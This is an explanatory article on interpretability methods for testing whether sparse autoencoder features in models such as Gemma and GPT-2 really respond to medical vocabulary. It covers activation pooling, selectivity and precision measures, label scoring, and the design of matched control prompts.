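# Testing whether features in small language models respond to medical and other domain vocabulary

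## Features, activations and the labels attached to them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a language model computes to produce its output. It often produces a catalogue of "features", which are patterns in the model's internal state. For each piece of text, a number measures how strongly each feature is present. Most catalogues also briefly describe what seems to raise each feature's number. Claims such as "this feature responds to medical terms" usually begin as one of these descriptions. Testing such a claim means finding out which texts raise the number, which don't, and how the feature affects the model.

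Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these catalogues. A typical entry is feature 4613 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The feature has three automatic labels, which are descriptions written by other language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "medical", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "medical terms and related concepts", and GPT-4o mini wrote "terms related to medical contexts or healthcare".

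These three labels predict different activations on a sentence like "The nurse checked the patient's warfarin before the medical students arrived." If the one-word label is right, the feature fires only on "medical". Under the second label, it should also fire on "warfarin", the name of a drug. Under the third, it should fire on "nurse" and "patient" too, since both belong to the setting of care, although neither is technical. If the word "medical" is removed, the feature should not fire at all under the first label, but its activity should hardly change under the other two. At most one of the three labels can be exactly right, and possibly none is, so they are hypotheses that still need to be tested by running such sentences through the model.

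The same page gives the feature's firing rate as 0.438% of tokens, about one in 230. It also lists the next words that the feature makes more likely, chiefly " medical", " healthcare", " clinics" and " physician". This list describes what the model is likely to write after the feature fires, rather than what makes it fire.

### Tokens, neurons and directions

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Common words usually get their own token, but rarer words, including many medical terms, are split into several. For example, GPT-2 Small has a token "utics", the end of words such as "therapeutics", and Neuronpedia lists it among the tokens that one of the model's features promotes. For Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia lists the promoted tokens "onuclear" and "ortic", presumably from "mononuclear" and "aortic".

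The splitting matters because these models process text from left to right. When the model processes the first piece of "mononuclear", it has no access to the rest of the word, so a feature for the whole term cannot fire before the last piece. A test that reads the activation only at the first piece would miss it. Some features respond more to how words are split than to what they mean. One example in Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, is a layer 2 feature that fires on the fragment "c" where the tokenizer has split a word.

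At each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers. Researchers usually examine the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. It has 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. A neuron is one position in such a layer's list, as the model itself defines it.

Looking for a single medical neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the leading explanation, superposition. Under this explanation, the network represents more things than it has neurons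 by assigning them to directions in the space of its internal states instead of to individual neurons. A flat sheet has room for only two perpendicular directions, but for any number that can be told apart. Directions that aren't perpendicular overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few are in use at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers can look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a transformer (the standard design of language model) with a single layer. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

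Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the two steps. Call the internal state at one token $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer list of $M$ activations, one per feature:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original state from those activations:

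$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Multiplying each row of the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ by $\mathbf{x}$ gives a raw score for one feature. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the scores, and the function $\sigma$ sets the low ones to zero. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. So a feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing at that token.

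Training adjusts all of these to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of nonzero features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Neither term measures whether a feature has a meaning, medical or otherwise. People can often make sense of the resulting directions, but this is an empirical finding and may not hold for any particular direction. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from any concepts the model itself uses. Most of the literature uses "features" for both.

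An SAE's whole set of features is usually called its dictionary. SAEs differ in how they force activations to zero. Early SAEs use a ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, and penalize the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of nonzero activations. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations at each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature, zeroes scores below it and leaves scores above it unchanged.

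### The models and their dictionaries

Most of the experiments on medical features use a handful of openly available models for which somebody has already trained and released SAEs.

| Model | Parameters | Features in one layer's dictionary | Zeroing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 70 million | 32,768 | ReLU |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU |
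| Gemma 3 4B | about 4 billion | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen3-8B | about 8 billion | 65,536 | TopK, K = 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | about 12 billion | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |

Bloom made the GPT-2 dictionaries. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs* page lists twelve of them, each with 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream and trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to every layer of Gemma 3. The largest dictionaries exist only for selected layers.

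A feature's number identifies it only within a particular dictionary. Neuronpedia lists dictionaries for GPT-2 Small from Bloom, OpenAI and Apollo Research, among others, and feature 9541 in one is unrelated to feature 9541 in another. SAE dictionaries also reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for the Gemma 3 dictionaries it used and about 34% for the Qwen one. Medical information can be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the absence of a medical feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

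### From tokens to a score for the whole text

An SAE gives one activation per feature per token, but most questions are about whole texts. The example below uses the sentence "The nurse gave her heparin for the clot." The split of "heparin" into tokens, the two features and their activations are all invented.

| Token | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 0 | 2 |
| gave | 0 | 1 |
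| her | 0 | 1 |
| hep | 0 | 2 |
| arin | 8 | 3 |
| for | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 1 |
| clot | 0 | 3 |
| . | 0 | 1 |

If a feature counts as firing when its activation exceeds 1.5, A fires on one token and B on four. With a threshold of 5, B does not fire at all, so a claim that a feature "fires" means little without the threshold.

Max-pooling scores the text by the feature's highest activation on any token. In the notation of Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for feature $f$ and a prompt $p$ of $T_p$ tokens:

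$$a_f(p) = \max_{1 \le t \le T_p} a_f(t,p)$$

Here A scores 8 and B scores 3. Mean-pooling averages the activations over the tokens, which gives A 0.8 and B 1.5 and reverses the ranking. A looks like a detector for one drug name, while B seems to track the topic, and each pooling method favours one of these kinds of feature.

The gap widens in longer texts. Adding forty tokens of small talk on which neither feature fires leaves the maxima unchanged but lowers the means to 0.16 and 0.3. Max-pooling has the opposite weakness. A single stray activation of 8 in a long recipe would give the recipe the same score for A as the heparin sentence, and a stray activation is more likely in a longer text.

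Fraile Navarro and colleagues studied 60 descriptions of patients' symptoms in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen3-8B. They chose max-pooling because Qwen's dictionary allows only 100 of its 65,536 features to be active at any token, so a feature's average over a long prompt is close to zero and dominated by noise. For the two Gemma models, the choice of pooling did not change their comparison.

Real activations can be on a very different scale from the invented ones. For three medical features in layer 29 of Gemma 3 4B, the highest activation in each case is either exactly zero or in the hundreds or thousands, up to about 3,500. Thresholds of 1 and 500 would therefore sort these cases identically, but neither carries over to another dictionary.

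The tokens on which those three features peak are more informative than the sizes. Fraile Navarro had found the features by comparing exam questions on medical and non-medical subjects, so "medical" would be the natural label for all three. Their strongest activations include "blood" in a phrase about a white blood cell count, "neck" in a remark about neck muscles and breathing, and "right" where a patient reports that the right lower belly was tender. "Right" is not a medical term. The feature may respond to clinical descriptions, or perhaps to locations on the body. Either would be a real response to medical text, but it would be inaccurate to say that the feature responds to medical terms.

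### How the labels come about

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) train SAEs on medical text alone and describe a careful method for labelling features automatically. They collect passages that activate a feature, drawing evenly from weak and strong activations, and mark the tokens where it peaks. They add the next tokens that the feature promotes most, which they find by multiplying its direction by the matrix that converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. A language model writes a description from this material. To check the description, they give it to a language model along with fresh passages and ask which ones activate the feature.

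Sampling from weak activations matters because many feature pages rely on the strongest examples, which Bloom warns "can be very misleading". A feature whose top twenty passages all come from clinics may fire mostly on other kinds of text. The check can also be too easy to pass. If the passages without the feature are about football and cookery, all three labels of Gemma's feature 4613 would probably pass, since any of them distinguishes medicine from football.

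Three more features have medical labels that don't seem to match what they respond to. The first, number 9541 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, has two labels on Neuronpedia, "medical and scientific terms" and "terms related to primary healthcare and medical services". But the tokens it promotes include " careg" (the start of "caregiver"), " beneficiary", " residence", " responsibility", " antagonist" and " school", which all commonly follow the word "primary". The feature may fire on "primary" and have got its medical labels from passages about primary care. Checking whether it also fires on "primary school" would largely settle this.

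Feature 28586 in layer 2 of Pythia-70M has the label "topics related to healthcare and medical conditions". Neuronpedia shows it firing on 1.354% of tokens, about one in 74. Bloom's rule of thumb from GPT-2 Small is that features firing on more than one in 100 tokens are generally hard to interpret. Two of the ten tokens that feature 28586 promotes most are "([@" and "[^", which open citations and footnotes in plain-text markup. The feature could represent the formatting of scientific papers rather than medical topics.

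The last example, feature 9099 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, promotes " Medicine", " Surgery", " Clinic" and " Psychiatry", so its connection with medicine seems real. But according to Neuronpedia it fires on only 0.011% of tokens, roughly one in 9,000, so it is unlikely to respond to medical vocabulary as a whole. The capital letters also fit its narrower label, "references to medical institutions and the field of medicine", better than its broader one, "medical terms and related information".

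### What the claim contains

"This feature responds to medical terms" therefore bundles together several claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The feature fires on medical text, at a stated threshold and with a stated way of pooling.
2. It stays quiet on other text. How much more it fires inside the domain than outside is its selectivity.
3. It follows the meaning. A particular word that comes with the domain ("primary") must not explain the response, and neither must a layout, such as that of a scientific paper.
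4. It covers the domain's wording, including drug names in several pieces and patients' plain speech. A feature for the names of clinics does not.
5. The match is not luck. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so even its smallest residual-stream dictionaries hold 425,984 features between them, and in a pool that size some will separate a short list of medical sentences from a short list of others by accident.
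6. The feature matters to what the model does. The list of promoted tokens shows only which way its direction would push the output if nothing later in the network interfered. Finding out whether the model relies on it takes an intervention: remove the feature's contribution, or add to it, and see whether the output changes.

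## How selectivity for a domain is measured

Researchers usually test whether a feature fires on medical text but not on other text by running the model on medical and non-medical texts and comparing the feature's activations. Several scores summarize this comparison, and the same feature can be highly selective by one score and barely selective by another. Most of these scores also don't measure how likely a text is to be medical if the feature fires on it, which is probably what a reader wants to know when told that "this feature responds to medical terms".

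### Comparing two groups of texts

Each text first needs a single score per feature, for example from max-pooling. The simplest comparison subtracts the mean score of the other texts, $\bar a_O$, from the mean score of the medical texts, $\bar a_M$. Features differ in scale, so a difference of 10 may be large for one feature and tiny for another. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the spread of scores within the groups:

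$$d = \frac{\bar a_M - \bar a_O}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_M-1)s_M^2 + (n_O-1)s_O^2}{n_M+n_O-2}}$$

Here $s_M$ and $s_O$ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and $n_M$ and $n_O$ are the numbers of texts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen medical text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, usually with half credit for a tie:

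$$\text{AUC} = P(a_M > a_O) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_M = a_O)$$

A useless feature gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The two features below are invented.

| Feature | Five medical passages | Five other passages | Difference of means | Cohen's d | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| D | 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 1.00 |

Feature C has the larger difference of means, entirely because of one passage, and it might detect only a single disease. Feature D activates more weakly but separates the groups completely, and it scores much higher on the other two measures. C's AUC is also misleading, because it is close to chance even though C never fires on a non-medical passage. A low AUC can therefore come from a narrow feature as well as from an indiscriminate one. The way ties are counted also matters, because most SAE features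 are zero on most texts. A formula that counts ties as losses would give C an AUC of 0.20.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, made this comparison for reasoning rather than medicine. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from general web text, cut each text to 64 tokens, and took each feature's maximum activation in each text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features they selected by AUC on mathematics problems had an average d of 0.83, which counts as large. Their average AUC was only 0.667, which means that, on average, a feature's activation was higher for a random reasoning text than for a random web text about two times in three.

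If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.83 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72. Real activations are much more lopsided. For candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report a mean activation of 416.5 and a median of 26.2 on web text. A few very large values can therefore dominate any score based on means.

Firing rates avoid that problem. Let $r$ be the share of medical texts on which the feature exceeds its threshold, and $q$ the share of other texts on which it does. Ma and colleagues also rank features by the ratio of the two rates, adding 0.01 to each so that they never divide by zero:

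$$\text{frequency ratio} = \frac{r + 0.01}{q + 0.01}$$

This ratio is a poor measure of coverage. A feature that fires on 8% of medical texts and no others scores 9, while one that fires on 90% of medical texts and 9% of others scores 9.1. The added 0.01 also makes the ratio less sensitive to differences between small values of $q$. With $r$ at 50%, reducing $q$ from 1% to 0.01% means the feature fires a hundred times less often outside the domain, but its score only doubles. Ma and colleagues found that d, AUC and the frequency ratio select largely the same features, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of selectivity.

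### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on medical text. Recall is the share of medical texts on which it fires, so it is the same as $r$. Precision depends on $r$ and $q$, but also on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all texts that are medical:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}$$

A feature's precision, the share of its firings that are on medical text, depends on how much of the test set is medical. If a feature fires on 70% of medical passages and 10% of others, the two percentages in the selection rule that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used on triage cases, its precision is 87.5% in a test set that is half medical. If only 2% of passages in ordinary text are medical, its precision there is 12.5%, because out of 10,000 passages it fires on 140 of the 200 medical ones and 980 of the 9,800 others.

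The feature is still informative, since a firing raises the chance that a passage is medical from 2% to 12.5%. But seven in eight of its firings are on passages about something else, so someone who read a random sample of them probably wouldn't call it a medical feature.

Moving the threshold changes the answer a great deal. The rates in this table are invented, with the example above in the second row.

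| Threshold | Medical passages firing | Other passages firing | Precision if half are medical | Precision if 2% are medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 1% | 98% | 45% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.1% | 99% | 75% |

The last two rows look almost equally good on the balanced test set. In ordinary text, the higher threshold raises precision from 45% to 75% but misses 85% of medical passages. So the feature may be selective at one threshold and cover most medical text at another, without doing both at any single threshold.

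Two features with the same AUC can differ widely in precision when the domain is rare. For a feature scored only as firing or not, AUC is $0.5 + (r-q)/2$, where $r$ is the firing rate inside the domain and $q$ is the rate outside it. A feature with rates of 70% and 10% has an AUC of 0.80, and so does one with rates of 62% and 2%. At a 2% base rate, the first has a precision of 12.5% and the second 39%.

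Small experiments can't estimate $q$ precisely enough for a rare domain, where it strongly affects precision. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 100 non-medical texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. With $r$ at 40% and a 2% base rate, precision could then be anywhere from 21% to 100%. Unscreened web text can instead lead to an overestimate of $q$. If 2% of the supposedly non-medical passages are medical, a feature that fires only on medical text, with $r$ at 70%, will seem to have a $q$ of 1.4%. At the same base rate, its calculated precision will be about 50%.

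With max-pooling, $q$ also depends on passage length. A feature that fires incorrectly on one token in 1,000, independently across tokens, will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token passages, so per-token and per-passage rates are not interchangeable.

A corpus drawn entirely from one domain can't show whether a feature is selective for that domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On that corpus, every feature has 100% precision for medical text, including one that fires on commas.

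### Arabic script and DNA in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic measured precision in a setting where it could define the category almost exactly. The researchers picked four features from the one-layer transformer. These seemed to respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. For each category they built a proxy, a formula that scores how much likelier a string $s$ is within the category than in the training data as a whole:

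$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{category})}{P(s)}$$

To estimate $P(s)$, the researchers multiplied the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string $s$. To estimate $P(s \mid \text{DNA})$, they treated the string as random letters from A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose eight such letters make up four tokens, each with a frequency of one in 100,000. Then $P(s \mid \text{DNA})$ is $(1/4)^8$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and $P(s)$ is $10^{-20}$. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 35, which is strong evidence for DNA. Because a token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text, they always scored groups of at least two tokens.

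For Arabic, they used Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is 1 if every character in $s$ belongs to Unicode's Arabic blocks and $10^{-10}$ otherwise, so the proxy is nearly a yes-or-no test. Because a feature may also respond to preceding text, they took the highest ratio among the strings ending at the current token.

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. By the base-rate formula, the feature was roughly 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other, compared with seven times for the medical feature with rates of 70% and 10%. Even in the Arabic feature's weakest range, the ratio was about 260.

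Anthropic calls precision "specificity", meaning that the context is usually present when the feature is on. In medical testing, specificity is the share of people without a disease who test negative, or $1-q$, and it can be high even when precision is poor. The feature with rates of 70% and 10% has a specificity of 90% in the medical sense.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between each feature and its proxy, which reflects precision and recall together.

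| Category | Correlation with proxy | What seems to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | The feature misses some tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which another Arabic feature fires |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first part of characters that the tokenizer splits |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own |

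The lower correlation for DNA and base64 comes mostly from the proxy, not the feature. When the DNA feature and its proxy differed, the text was usually DNA that the proxy missed, such as "TGG AGT", which the formula doesn't recognize because of the space. A weak correlation can therefore mean that either the feature or the proxy is poor, and finding out which requires reading the examples where they differ.

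Anthropic says that it chose these four features because they were easy to analyse, and gives text about fantasy games as a case where a simple proxy would be difficult. A proxy for medical text is at least as hard to build. Arabic script can be identified from a short list of characters, but no similar list identifies medical text, because ordinary clinical words such as "discharge", "culture" and "positive" have other uses. One could build a proxy from word frequencies in medical and general text, but it would give a low score to "my chest feels tight when I climb the stairs". It would therefore understate the selectivity of a feature that correctly responded to this sentence.

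Later studies replaced the formula with other definitions of the category. Ma and colleagues classify texts by source, so anything from a reasoning dataset counts as reasoning. This works for any domain with its own corpus, but the definition then includes everything else that sets the corpus apart, such as its layout. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use another language model's judgement. They also keep *Towards Monosemanticity*'s practice of sampling weak activations as well as strong ones.

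### Why the strongest examples mislead

A feature's strongest examples can be misleading, and the Arabic feature's rise from 25% to 98% is a mild case of this. The hypothetical feature below fires 1,000 times, with activations from 0 to 11.

| Activation | Firings | On medical text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| 1 to 5 | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| 5 to 11 | 20 | 20 (100%) |

Only 248 of the 1,000 firings, about 25%, are on medical text, even though the top twenty examples are all medical.

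Anthropic divided each feature's range into 11 equal-width intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew examples evenly from them. Paulo and colleagues draw from deciles, which each hold a tenth of the firings. The two methods can give very different results. In the invented feature, 90% of the firings lie below 1, but only one of the 11 equal intervals does. Averaging over the intervals gives about 78% medical (if the share is 60% throughout the middle range), while averaging over deciles gives the true 25%. Equal intervals are good for showing how a feature changes with strength, provided that each interval gets its own score, as in Anthropic's study, while deciles show what a typical firing looks like.

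Weak firings arguably matter less than strong ones, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Weighting each firing in the table by its activation, taken as the midpoint of its range, raises the medical share from 25% to 46%. But Anthropic notes that for larger models there is no conclusive argument that stronger activations have stronger effects. The weighted share is also meant to measure the feature's influence on the model rather than when it fires.

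In the Anthropic study, one author rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. Scores went up to 14 and partly reflected how well the examples fitted a single interpretation. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, but intervals with weaker activations fitted their interpretations less well. One possible cause is that an SAE has learned a direction at a slight angle to the one that matches the concept, so unrelated text produces small activations.

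### Detection: testing the label

Detection scoring measures how well a label predicts a feature's behaviour. A language model is given the label and a set of texts, without any activations, and predicts which texts make the feature fire. The experimenters then compare its predictions with the real activations. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features this way, each on 100 texts where the feature fired, ten from each decile, and 100 where it did not.

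The test was used to compare ways of writing labels. Labels based only on a feature's strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the texts on which it fired weakly. Overall, they scored lower than labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A test that used only strong examples would not have shown this difference. However, sampling the whole range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

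Detection doesn't require the judge to say which token caused the firing. For feature 4613 in Gemma 2 2B, the labels "medical" and "medical terms and related concepts" would do equally well on texts that contain both the word "medical" and a drug name. In fuzzing, another test by Paulo and colleagues, the judge sees particular tokens marked and decides whether the marking is correct. If "warfarin" were marked, the two labels would require different answers. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, since a label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts tends to do better on fuzzing than on detection.

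Other designs use far fewer texts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 per feature: two with the strongest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation strength and ten at random. A judge who always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14, or 71%. If 2% of random texts are medical, the ten random ones have an 82% chance of including no medical text.

This matters most for labels that are too broad. For example, a feature labeled "medical" might fire only on drug names, in 5% of medical passages. The judge correctly answers "yes" for all 100 texts on which the feature fires. Of 100 random texts on which it doesn't fire, about two are medical, and the judge wrongly answers "yes" for those. The label scores 99%, even though the feature fires on only one in 20 medical passages in ordinary text.

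Reweighting the test to match natural frequencies doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic tried this and found that nearly all the weight went to random text, because most features fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million. A label could then score well by predicting almost no firing anywhere, while even a small rate of false predictions lowered its score sharply.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues against scoring labels, because a poor score may reflect how the label was written rather than the feature. It proposes using the activating texts directly, for instance by asking a judge to pick out a text that doesn't activate the feature from among several that do. This can show that the activating texts have something in common, but testing whether they share medical content still requires a label or a definition.

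Better negative examples would help more with the drug-name feature. A hundred medical passages that mention no drug would show that the label "medical" is too broad, since the judge would answer "yes" to all of them and the feature would fire on none. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of non-activating texts needs further work.

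## Building matched medical and non-medical prompts

A feature that fires on hospital notes but not on football reports could be responding to illness, long words, numbers with units or the passive voice. Good comparison texts differ from the medical ones in the property being tested and in as little else as possible. Researchers first built such texts to test models' answers, and their methods can be used on features with some changes.

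### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single respect. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with 67,000 generated minimal pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The sentences in each pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so if a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, grammar is the likely reason.

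A contrast set extends the idea to any task with right answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from one test item, the pivot, and have experts make small edits that usually change the correct answer. The edits leave any accidental cues in place. In SNLI, for example, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is yes. A model can therefore score well by treating "cat" as a sign that the answer is no. If an edit changes the answer to yes but keeps the word "cat", this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Across ten datasets, models did worse on contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

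Gardner and colleagues also define contrast consistency, which credits a model for a set only if it gets every item right. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would get credit for a seven-item set only 48% of the time.

For a feature, the contrast set tests a description, because a feature can't be right or wrong the way a model's answer can. If a feature labelled "medical" fires on a legal term, the label is wrong, but the model may be working correctly. Consistency means that every activation falls on the side of the threshold that the description predicts.

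A feature test also needs edits that change the wording but keep the meaning, which contrast sets leave out. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire much more on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. By the same requirements, a medical feature should stop firing when a legal term replaces "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) but keep firing when "his heart was racing" replaces it.

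Max-pooling a feature's activations over the whole sentence can hide a real difference between the two prompts, because the model processes text from left to right and every activation before the exchanged word is identical in both. Suppose a feature fires at 6 on "doctor", which comes before the exchanged word in both sentences, then at 5 on "tachycardia" in one and not at all on the legal term in the other. Max-pooling over the whole sentence gives 6 for both, while taking the maximum from the exchanged word onwards gives 5 and 0.

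Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, since the set may then reflect that model's quirks. The risk is probably greater when testing features. An experimenter who looks at activations first and drops the sentences that don't produce the expected ones will end up with a set that confirms the feature's label.

### What else sets medical text apart

SAE training may itself favour accidental cues. Ma and colleagues model an internal state as a stable cue, such as a recurring word, plus a component that varies with the wording and spreads over many directions. Suppose the cue has size 4 along one direction, and the varying component has a total size of 4 spread evenly over 100 others, with 0.4 in each. If the directions are perpendicular and the L1 penalty has $\lambda = 2$, the best trade-off between error and penalty subtracts 1 from each activation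 and sets anything below 1 to zero. The cue then has an activation of 3, and the varying component has none. In medical text, the word "patient" could be the cue and the variety of illnesses the varying component. Ma and colleagues offer this model as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not a full description of SAE training.

Medical text has many such cues. The table pairs each with a control that keeps the cue and removes the medicine, or the reverse.

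| Cue | Medical example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | "hematoma" | An equally rare legal or geological term in the same sentence |
| Greek and Latin word parts | "hypotension" | "hypotenuse", or "pericarp" (the wall of a fruit) |
| Several tokens per word | A drug name in three pieces | A non-medical word in three pieces |
| Abbreviations | "ECG" | "GPS" |
| Numbers with units | "5 mg" in a prescription | "5 mm" in a building plan |
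| Passive sentences | "The patient was given heparin" | "The nurse gave the patient heparin" |
| Case-report register | "A 54-year-old man presented with fever" | A geological survey or a court's summary of the facts |
| Length | A full page of clinical notes | Other text cut to the same number of tokens |

Matching words by frequency and token count takes the most preparation. The experimenter counts how often each medical term and each candidate partner occurs in a large sample of general text, ideally text like the model's training data. The ratio between two counts matters more than the difference, so a word that occurs 50 times per billion words is close to one that occurs 100 times but not to one that occurs 5,000 times. The experimenter then runs every word through the model's own tokenizer, in the position it will have in the sentence, because a capital letter or a preceding space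 can change how the word is split. A pair that matches in GPT-2 Small may not match in Gemma, which uses a different tokenizer. Matching lengths the way BLiMP does would not be enough, because Warstadt and colleagues measure length in vocabulary entries, and "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each.

Careful matching can leave a prompt set with few of the long, rare medical terms that the label describes, because short, common ones such as "flu" are the easiest to pair with ordinary words.

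Prompts that test for sentence patterns can borrow a design from experiments on human language processing. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) uses recordings taken while Dutch speakers heard ordinary sentences, "Jabberwocky" sentences and word lists. The ordinary sentences have word meaning, sentence meaning and syntax. The Jabberwocky sentences keep the syntax but replace the content words with invented ones. The word lists keep the meanings of single words but have no syntax.

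The same changes can be made to a clinical sentence such as "The patient was given heparin for the clot". If a feature still fires when nonsense words replace the content words, as in "The plovent was drimmed skolarin for the blat", it follows the sentence pattern of clinical notes. If a feature still fires when the original words are scrambled, as in "clot the heparin given for was patient the", the pattern can't explain the response. But scrambling doesn't show whether the feature responds to the words or the topic, because the scrambled version is still recognizably about medicine.

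Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used such a control in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained probes, simple models that read information from another model's internal state, to recover the grammatical structure of ordinary sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. When they substituted invented words of the same grammatical type and tested the probes again, the share of grammatical links that one probe identified correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The probes had partly relied on word meaning to predict syntax, though they caution that the fault may lie in the probes and not in the models. A supposed medical feature may have the opposite problem and respond to syntax when it seems to respond to meaning.

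### A small set in full

The set below has 18 sentences in seven groups.

| Group | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Medical term | His sister asked whether the tachycardia was serious. / He knew that the neuropathy could last for years. / The second letter described the hematoma in detail. |
| Legal term, same frame | His sister asked whether the malfeasance was serious. / He knew that the indemnity could last for years. / The second letter described the easement in detail. |
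| Medical term as a mere word | She played "tachycardia" in Scrabble for ninety points. / The spelling contest ended on "neuropathy". / Nobody got "hematoma" in the crossword. |
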